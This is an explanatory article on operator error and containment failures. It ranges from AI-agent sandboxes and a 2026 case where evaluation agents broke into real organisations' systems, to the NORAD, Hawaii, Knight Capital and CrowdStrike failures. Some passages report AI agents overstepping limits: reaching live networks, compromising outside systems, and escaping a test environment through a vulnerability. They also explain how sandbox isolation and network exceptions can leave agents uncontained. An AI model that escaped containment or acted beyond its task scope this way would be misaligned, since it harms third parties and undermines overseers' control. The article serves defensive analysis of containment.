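# Operator error and containment failures in AI systems and simulations

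## Containment and the people who maintain it

Containment is the set of technical and organisational limits that people place on a computer system to keep its effects inside a chosen environment. Operators are the people who configure, run and supervise the system, whether they work for its owner or for a contractor. Containment can fail because the system breaks through a limit or because an operator wrongly believes a limit is in place.

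Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises for AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can take actions as well as produce text. The prompt told the agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The AI company ran the tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and neither knew that a misconfiguration, a setting that differs from what the operator intended or believed, had left the machines online. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise.

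### The parts of a sandbox

Operators usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where code can run without reaching other systems. The model requests a tool by producing text, and the harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and limits, reads the request and carries it out. *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for an open-source testing toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the tool call runs in the main test process, while the shell command or Python code inside the call runs in the sandbox. The sandbox may be a container, which shares the core of its operating system with the host machine, or a virtual machine, which has its own operating system.

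AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping onto the host machine or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's access to outside systems, including the internet. Strength on one axis does not make up for weakness on another. In Anthropic's tests, the models did not need to compromise a host, because the network was open.

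Operators rarely shut off the network completely, because an agent may need software packages, somewhere to store results, or access to another model. When AISI researchers closed the external network around one test agent, they kept internal proxies, relay services through which the agent could reach language-model interfaces. Such services connect the sandbox to something outside it, so in practice a "closed" network has exceptions, and somebody has to know what they are. Straiker, a security vendor, describes an evaluation system called Heimdall in which each attempt starts with a new virtual machine, storage volume, network identity and set of credentials, and the hardware that hosts the attempt does not have final control over network isolation. A vendor's description is weak evidence that a design works, but it shows how many separate things operators have to configure.

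Different people set them. The split varies between organisations; a common arrangement looks like this.

| Part | What it limits | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tools | What the agent knows of its task and what it can ask for | Researchers who design the test |
| Container or virtual machine | What the agent's code can touch on the host | Infrastructure engineers, or the vendor that builds the environment |
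| Network rules | Which outside addresses the agent's traffic can reach | Whoever administers the network or cloud account |
| Credentials | Which accounts and data the agent can use | Account owners, and the engineer who puts the keys in the environment |
| Shared services | What the agent can fetch or send through a relay | A platform team that serves many projects |
| Monitoring | What the operator can see, and how soon | Research staff for transcripts, security staff for network logs |

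In the 2026 tests, Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular supplied the environment. The false statement was a sentence in Anthropic's prompt about the network Irregular had supplied.

### Older statements of the problem

Computer scientists described the difficulty decades before AI agents came into use. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing anything back to the program's owner. Lampson called constraining the program in this way the confinement problem, and he pointed out that confinement is a condition imposed on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself.

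The simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed a rule he called transitivity, under which anything a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The designers of the trusted part, chiefly the core of the operating system, then have to find and block every channel that could leak information. Lampson sorted these channels into storage that an outside program can later read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine. He doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

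Closing all of these channels also slows a system considerably. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead but that closing the covert ones imposed "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty." Lampson himself acknowledged that a customer might accept some leakage and only limit its rate.

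Lampson's problem is narrower than that of an agent's operator, who worries about actions as well as data, but two of his points still apply. Transitivity applies directly to a sandbox's package stores and proxies, since the confined program can call them. Lampson also noticed that a customer can see from the wrong answers that a program does its job badly, but generally gets no sign that a program is leaking data.

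Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for access control mechanisms. Three of them are most relevant to containment.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless its designer has explicitly permitted it. A modern allowlist follows this principle by naming the permitted destinations and refusing all others. The argument for this approach is that it makes omissions easier to notice. When an entry is missing from an allowlist, a legitimate request fails and a user complains, whereas an entry missing from a list of forbidden destinations can go unnoticed because everything keeps working. An internet connection that a test does not need can go unnoticed for the same reason, since the test runs well with the connection open.

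Complete mediation requires checking that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. An instruction in a prompt does not meet this requirement, because the network passes traffic whether or not the agent complies.

Least privilege gives each program and each user only the access that the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it helps even when nobody has foreseen the error. Least privilege and the allowlist both reappear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from three US agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

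Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative goal, so to prove success, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

### Three ways out

A system can leave its environment by an open path, through a software flaw, or because the operator left the environment open on purpose. The traffic may look the same from outside in all three cases, but the operator's position is quite different in each.

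An open path is a route out of the sandbox that the operator left available, so using it requires no software flaw. Anthropic classifies its own 2026 incidents as open paths. The operator wrongly believes the sandbox is closed, and a simple check from inside it before the test begins, such as a request to an outside address, would usually reveal the mistake.

A software flaw can break containment even when the operator has configured everything as intended. Anthropic contrasts its case with that of OpenAI, whose models left an isolated test environment in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A trial connection would not reveal such a flaw, so protecting outsiders depends on further barriers behind the first and on someone watching. The operator's choices still matter, because a flaw in a proxy is a risk only if someone has connected the agent to that proxy.

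Some operators knowingly leave an environment open to the internet, because they want realism or the task needs live access. Instructions are then the only limit on where the agent may go, so containment depends on the agent following them and on the instructions covering whatever situations arise. The UK AI Security Institute and Trajectory Labs both ran tests of this kind in 2026. An operator may also omit instructions it would want. Anthropic's prompts put no limits on where a model might look for its target, and the company now thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. That is plausible, but the company reached this view after the fact and has not reported a controlled test of it.

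### Slips, mistakes, violations and latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, provides terms for what operators get wrong. In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), he distinguishes failures of execution from failures of planning, and errors from violations.

In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, gives the example of someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster. Forgetting a step altogether is a lapse. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a person washes a wool jumper at a temperature that suits cotton, having set the dial as they intended. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, as when a warehouse worker props open a fire door to move boxes faster.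 Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes violations as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious, and most come from a wish to get the job done.

Slips, mistakes and violations need different remedies. According to HSE, slips happen to skilled people doing familiar work, and training cannot eliminate them, but better design makes them rarer. Training in good procedures helps reduce mistakes. Addressing a violation requires finding out why the rule interfered with the work.

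In the book chapter, Reason treats the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as involving a slip, in which an operator mishandled a control. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, stresses instead that the operators violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Both accounts can be true, because one accident can involve both slips and violations. Reason also warns in the chapter against judging the size of an error by its result. Using the wrong switch in a kitchen causes mild embarrassment, but a comparable slip at a reactor helped to destroy it.

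Reason also distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure, such as leaving a pan on a lit stove, is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. A latent condition, such as a flat battery in a smoke alarm, is an existing weakness that does no harm until something else exposes it. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, though Reason adds that these decisions were not necessarily mistaken at the time. He pictures a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident normally happens only when holes in many slices line up. People can look for latent conditions and repair them before anything happens, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

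In these terms, the live connection in Anthropic's tests was a latent condition, harmless until a model looked beyond its assigned target. The shared belief that no connection existed looks like a mistake, because people did what they meant to do but on a false premise. This reading is tentative because it depends on what individuals intended, and Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between two companies, not the decisions of the people who set up the machines.

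### Testing with the safeguards off

A public AI product also has several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and monitor for misuse. Before a release, they often deliberately remove some of these layers to measure what the underlying model can do, because a classifier that blocks an attack also hides whether the model could have completed it. They need to know this early so they can decide which safeguards to build.

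Anthropic ran its 2026 tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses with its public models, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The models still had their safety training. Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too.

Once the other layers are gone, the environment has to catch whatever they would have caught. Anthropic accepts this and considers such testing safe only if the containment is adequate. Safety training may still hold a model back, but an operator cannot rely on it, because how well it works in an unreleased model is one of the unknowns. In a statement in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA describes the agencies' guidance as aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

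Test environments have not always received as much care as other systems. Anthropic observes that an exercise full of fictional companies can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. The company now argues that such environments should meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

### Control incidents and near misses

Until October 2026 the US government had no standard term for an agent that exceeds its limits unprompted. NIST, NSA and CISA then defined a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures, explicit or implicit, that define the scope of the task or preserve human oversight. An incident need not harm anyone outside the organisation. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future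 work and for now ask organisations to set their own criteria. They write "super intelligence" where most people write AI, wording that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces to an executive order.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies count actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for the agent to read and obey, or if they come from a model into which someone has deliberately built a backdoor. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. One event can fall into both categories.

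An event can still meet the definition when the operator's own error contributed to it. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. A harder case is an exercise in which the operator tells an agent to break into a fictional company and it breaks into a real one, because the operator did instruct it to attack. But the real company was outside the task's intended scope, and the definition covers implicit policies, so the most natural reading is that the event counts.

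TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for the organisations affected. A company whose data an agent has copied does suffer the same loss whether or not an attacker's text caused the copying. In the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green treats the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Her reading is more useful for studying containment, because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different fix from one that departs from its mandate on its own. The victim's loss would still fall under the older definition of a cybersecurity incident.

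NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. An operator who finds a live connection and closes it before any agent uses it has probably had one. Safety researchers often define the term differently. Reason defines near misses as unsafe acts that had no consequences but could have had bad ones, and he calls them "free lessons". If an agent leaves its sandbox but damages nothing, that would be a near miss under Reason's definition but could be a control incident under the agencies' definition. Neither of the agencies' terms covers failures that involve no AI agent, such as officers mistaking exercise data for a real missile attack, so Reason's older vocabulary is needed for those cases.

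## Exercises taken for real events: NORAD in 1979 and Hawaii in 2018

In 1979 the joint US-Canadian North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) watched for missile attacks from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers collected satellite and radar reports and sent warnings to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November data from a simulated attack entered this system, and officers at all four posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet strike.

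### Testing on a live warning system

NORAD was still developing 427M, the computer system it relied on for warnings. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that engineers had been testing software on the live system and that test data had accidentally entered the warning computers. The programme was about five years late and short of computing power. GAO blamed the delays on unsuitable standard computers and on management split among eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices. It blamed the false alert on faulty operating procedures and did not link it to the delays. But the delays kept development and live warning on the same machines for years, which was a latent condition in Reason's sense.

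The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, says newspapers distorted what happened when they reported that a NORAD staff member had loaded the wrong tape. Its *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to attack-simulation software that was being used to test the 427M computers and somehow moved into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. It is therefore unclear whether any one person made a mistake, but test software could reach the displays that officers used to judge whether the country was under attack.

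### What the officers did, and what contradicted the display

Some of the first steps were meant to keep forces and commanders from being destroyed on the ground. NORAD alerted its interceptor squadrons, and ten fighters took off. The plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, adds that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

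Officers also convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), duty officers held 1,544 routine calls at the lowest level in 1979, plus 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. The second level brought in senior figures such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the military convened only four of these conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The third level would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one.

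The warning system used two independent kinds of sensor, satellites that detected the heat of rocket motors and ground radars that tracked the missiles, so a false reading in one was unlikely to appear in the other. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers, so officers elsewhere could compare the raw data with NORAD's version. The simulated attack entered the system at NORAD's computers, and the sensors detected no launches.

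The best-known account of that comparison comes from Robert Gates's memoir, which the Archive quotes. At three in the morning, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. A minute before he meant to telephone President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely, because Hart and Goldwater report that the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time.

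Nothing about the November display would have revealed the error. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern matched an all-out attack, and that its appearance at four sites at once made a local glitch seem unlikely. Good exercises are designed to be realistic, so officers cannot expect to recognise one because it looks implausible.

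NORAD responded by building a separate $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs. It worked like the 427M system but had no electrical or physical connection to it. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, and the facility began operating on 29 September 1980. GAO judged that false alerts like the one in November should not recur, because engineers no longer tested on the live system.

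### The failed component of June 1980

A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment, not exercise data, caused the alarms of 3 and 6 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

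On 3 June SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, officers at every post concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the supposed attack followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different numbers. In November the false picture had been the same at all four posts, so officers had no such mismatch to alert them.

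Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The separate test facility was still months from opening. The false attack reappeared on the live displays, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

NORAD then changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It also added a display showing what its computers were sending to the other posts, which its staff had been unable to see. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. It changed its instructions so that, in most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds.

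Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but he trusted "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible. The Archive contrasts this with political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater thought the safeguards had worked in June, but they asked whether officers still sorting out false data could have handled a real attack. In 1985 GAO testified that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false events but that they were still occurring.

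### The Hawaii drill

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began preparing for a missile attack in 2017, when tensions with North Korea were high. It started running drills before it had a comprehensive plan, according to *'All Hazards' report recommends major changes* (Office of the Governor of Hawaii, 2018). At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, it sent phones and broadcasters across the state an alert of an incoming missile, adding that this was not a drill.

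The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, investigated, and its final report describes confusion before the drill began. The night-shift supervisor decided to run the drill at a few minutes' notice as the day shift arrived, iNFOnews reported. The day-shift supervisor thought it was for the night shift, and so was not in position to supervise the officers who took part. TV Technology's *Human Error, Poor Safeguards Contribute to False Missile Alarm, FCC Finds* reports that the night supervisor then telephoned the warning centre, posing as US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real attack, and played a recording.

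The recording opened and closed with "exercise" spoken three times, but in between it included the sentence "This is not a drill." KALW (2018) reported that the FCC treated that sentence as a departure from standard procedure. The state's own investigation, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that the supervisor had taken the script from the agency's checklist manual, which used the phrase for actual attacks. The agency had therefore given its staff a script for a real attack and relied on them to mark it as a drill. The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", which everyone else in the room heard clearly.

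Staff only simulated most of the checklist, including sounding the sirens and calling the counties, but for the alert an officer had to log in to the real alerting software. Its menu offered both a test alert, which went only to the agency, and a live alert, which went to the public. The officer chose the live alert. The software asked for confirmation without naming the message about to go out, and the officer clicked "yes". The agency had completed the drill 26 times before, and each time avoiding a false public alert had depended on someone choosing the right item from that menu.

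The officer's account affects which remedy would work. If the officer had meant to pick the test alert, the error would have been a slip, and a clearer menu might have prevented it. If the officer believed a missile was coming, the error was a mistake in Reason's sense, and the officer would probably have confirmed even a prompt reading "real-world missile alert". A second officer who had heard "exercise" could have stopped the alert, but the agency did not require a second officer to approve the message, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

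Oliveira also recorded that colleagues had worried about this officer for more than ten years and that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. Despite this history, managers let the officer send a statewide alert alone. The agency later dismissed the officer. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

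### Thirty-eight minutes

Agency staff recognised the error almost at once. They received the alert on their own phones at 8:07 and were already telling callers that it was false. By 8:09 they were telling the counties. At 8:10 the state's adjutant general checked with Pacific Command, according to the agency's timeline in Big Island Now. The public learned much later, because nobody had prepared a correction.

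According to Oliveira's timeline, the day supervisor told the officer to cancel the alert at 8:12, but the officer sat without responding until a colleague took over the mouse. The cancellation took effect at 8:13. It stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but sent nothing to the phones that had already received it. The agency posted on Twitter at 8:20, where only its followers would receive the message directly. Officials did not settle on a type of correction until 8:27. They then consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency, wrongly believing they had to, and began drafting at 8:32. The correction reached phones, televisions and radios at 8:45.

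The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear message. Oliveira thought the delay would not have happened if the agency had written one in the previous two months. Federal rules required state plans to cover sending emergency information but, as the FCC later acknowledged, did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

### Markers, second sources and separate equipment

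Exercise data needs a marker that stays with it wherever it is sent. The Hawaii recording was marked as an exercise only at the beginning and end, so anyone who missed those words heard what sounded like a real attack message. The marker was also only spoken, so the alerting software could not detect that a drill was under way and would send a live message as readily as a test. A stronger design would put the terminal into an exercise mode that could not send messages to the public. NORAD's filler messages had a related weakness, since a few wrong digits could make routine traffic look like an attack.

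Markers can fail, so staff also need a source that the simulation does not feed. NORAD's officers had the direct sensor lines. Hawaii's staff could call Pacific Command, which took only minutes, but their checklist did not tell them to do so before sending the alert. Because the drill had imitated a call from Pacific Command, only a new call to headquarters would have been an independent check. Calling back takes time, and the checklist stressed speed because people would have only minutes to shelter. Markers and independent sources are also safeguards against the opposite error, which AI models made in 2026 when they mistook real systems for simulated ones.

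NORAD's test facility removed the path that tests had shared with the live displays, so a careless engineer there could no longer make a simulated attack appear on them. Oliveira's proposed practice computer would separate Hawaii's drills from the live alert system in the same way. *Report on Standard Operating Procedures for Emergency Alerting*, by the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council, an FCC advisory body, also recommends separate test and live environments. Removing "This is not a drill" from the script, rewording the confirmation prompt and avoiding drills at shift changes are easier, but operators could still send a live alert during a drill if they weren't paying attention.

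Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that by February 2018 Hawaii's emergency management agency had changed its procedures to require two people to approve any test or live alert. Oliveira wanted the software to enforce this by requiring a supervisor's password. That would be harder to skip than a written rule, although two people can share the same false belief.

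A completely separate practice computer cannot show whether a real alert will reach the public. Hawai'i Free Press' *The FCC is changing up the country's emergency alert system* (2018) reports that in July 2018 the FCC set out procedures for "live code" tests, which use the same codes and processes as real emergencies. Staff can train on separate equipment, but an occasional test still has to use the live path, and the marker and the prepared correction matter most for that test.

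## Faulty software releases: Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Operators also take a risk whenever they install something new on a live system, even if they have tested it elsewhere. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician left one of eight servers without an update. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, which like Knight was not under attack, sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed millions of Windows computers.

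### An old function and a reused flag

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated Knight and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders, known as parent orders, into child orders that it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter of the shares bought or sold showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg would then have kept sending child orders after a parent order was complete, but the fault did no harm as long as nobody switched the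 function on.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote router code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting on orders, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that "yes" would start the new function instead. The plan was safe only if every server received the update, because on any server without it the flag would still start Power Peg.

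Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to the eighth server. In Reason's terms, this looks like a lapse. Nobody noticed the omission because Knight had no written procedure for installing code on the router and did not require a second technician to check the work.

### Ninety-seven e-mails and 45 minutes

Staff had about an hour and a half to find the error before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. The router was already handling some orders for early trading, and between about 8:01 and the opening an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails should have puzzled anyone who read them, because Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Nobody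 acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

The router sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes. They produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute of trading, though the final loss also depended on what happened when Knight got rid of the positions.

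In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account but had not connected it to anything that would block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

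Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That was a natural thing to try, because the trouble had started on the day the code came into use. But this left Power Peg on all eight servers while orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers started to behave like the eighth. Anyone who keeps a system running after a partial repair is relying on the diagnosis being right, as OpenAI did when it resumed tests in 2026.

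The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also thought Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The trading losses had already pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

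Ten months earlier, Knight had made an error much like NORAD's. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems in October 2011, one trading desk kept using the test data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check for test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight's compliance reviews were similarly narrow. They mostly listed existing controls and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

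### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a customer's computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies do this to see activity across the whole machine and to stop attackers from disabling their products. But kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can, so an error there may crash the whole computer.

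CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days after the outage, describes the two ways the company updated the sensor. New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent "Rapid Response Content", files that tell the sensor which behaviour to look for. These went to all customers without a staged rollout, because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new threats. Although the company stressed that these files are configuration data and not code, the sensor acts on them inside the kernel, so a bad file can do as much damage as bad code.

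CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's tests did not reveal the mismatch because the test files used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. The first four sets of matching rules that CrowdStrike released for the template, in March and April, also used a wildcard there and worked normally.

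On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

A program called the Content Validator had checked the new rules and passed them. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the validator. Its later analysis still lists a logic error there, but also explains why the check failed. The check relied on the definition, which stated that the sensor would supply 21 values. The rules matched the definition, but the definition did not match the sensor, so the validator missed the error. Two officers approving an alert can miss an error in the same way if they share a false belief.

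CrowdStrike said it was confident in the release because of the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. All three reasons seemed reasonable, but none involved the sensor reading a real value from the 21st field. The four earlier successes had used a wildcard in that field, so they were not evidence that it worked.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. It affected Windows machines that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during that time. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

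Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, some kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, so customers had to use a workaround. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that, compared with the week before the update, more than 97 percent of sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about one percent from week to week, so the 29 July figure was within the normal range and recovery took up to ten days.

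### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, operators send a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. Engineers call the first small release a canary. CrowdStrike now sends each new set of rules through a canary test and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step to examine data from the machines. Google learned a similar lesson when engineers changed a caching setting that they were "pretty sure" was harmless and took YouTube down for 13 minutes. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a canary for every change.

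Staging would probably have confined the CrowdStrike crash to the first group, because the sensor failed soon after it received the file. The operators would still have needed to watch for machines that stopped sending data, since a crashed computer may be unable to report the crash. Staging the four earlier releases would not have revealed the fault, because none of them triggered it. Waiting between stages also delays most customers' protection against new kinds of attack, which limits how long a security company can wait.

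Knight had already staged its release, but this did not prevent the failure. The exchange's new programme did not start until 1 August, so Knight had little chance between stages to see how its servers would handle the new orders. The faulty server was also the one that had not been updated, so watching the updated servers would not have revealed the problem. A more useful trial would have limited the number of orders instead of the number of servers, by sending one small flagged order through each of the eight servers. Even that trial would have needed a quick way to stop trading, because each parent order on 1 August led to about 19,000 trades on average.

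Rollback means returning to the previous version of a piece of software. Automatic rollback does this as soon as errors pass a set level, without waiting for a person to decide. CrowdStrike could have spared many machines by withdrawing its file sooner, but rollback could not reach computers that could not stay online. In November, Microsoft (2024) announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators use Windows Update to send a fix to machines that cannot start.

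Knight tried to fix the fault by rolling back its software, but this spread it, and an automatic rollback would probably have spread it sooner. Going back to an old version is safe only if that version can handle the data now coming in. Knight's old code could not, because the meaning of the flag had changed. Using a new flag for the new function, or deleting Power Peg in an earlier update, would have avoided this.

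### Stop controls and checks on what is installed

A stop control can halt a system before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Google calls its version a "Big Red Button". This safeguard would have helped Knight most once the market had opened, because the losses grew while staff searched for the cause. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when their results passed a limit, but the router had no similar control.

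The $2 million limit on Knight's account could have automatically triggered a halt. The router built up unwanted positions at an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so it would have passed the limit within seconds. But a limit that tight might also have halted legitimate trading on other days, which gives a firm a reason not to connect it to a stop control. No stop control could have undone the trades Knight had already made.

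A control to stop distribution of CrowdStrike's update would have worked much like withdrawing it early, and would not have helped machines that had already crashed. After the outage, the company gave customers more control over when they received content updates. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* describes a setting that pauses them altogether. The sensor keeps working, but it becomes less effective as new detection data comes out. Leaving updates paused therefore reduces the risk from a bad release but increases the risk from attackers.

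Operators also need to test a stop control before they depend on it, to learn how it works and to make sure they can restart the system afterwards. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) describes an operator who accidentally shut down three of the six servers that handled one group of users. The company could not control the servers or their power remotely, so someone had to travel to the building to restart them. Users had degraded service for 37 minutes.

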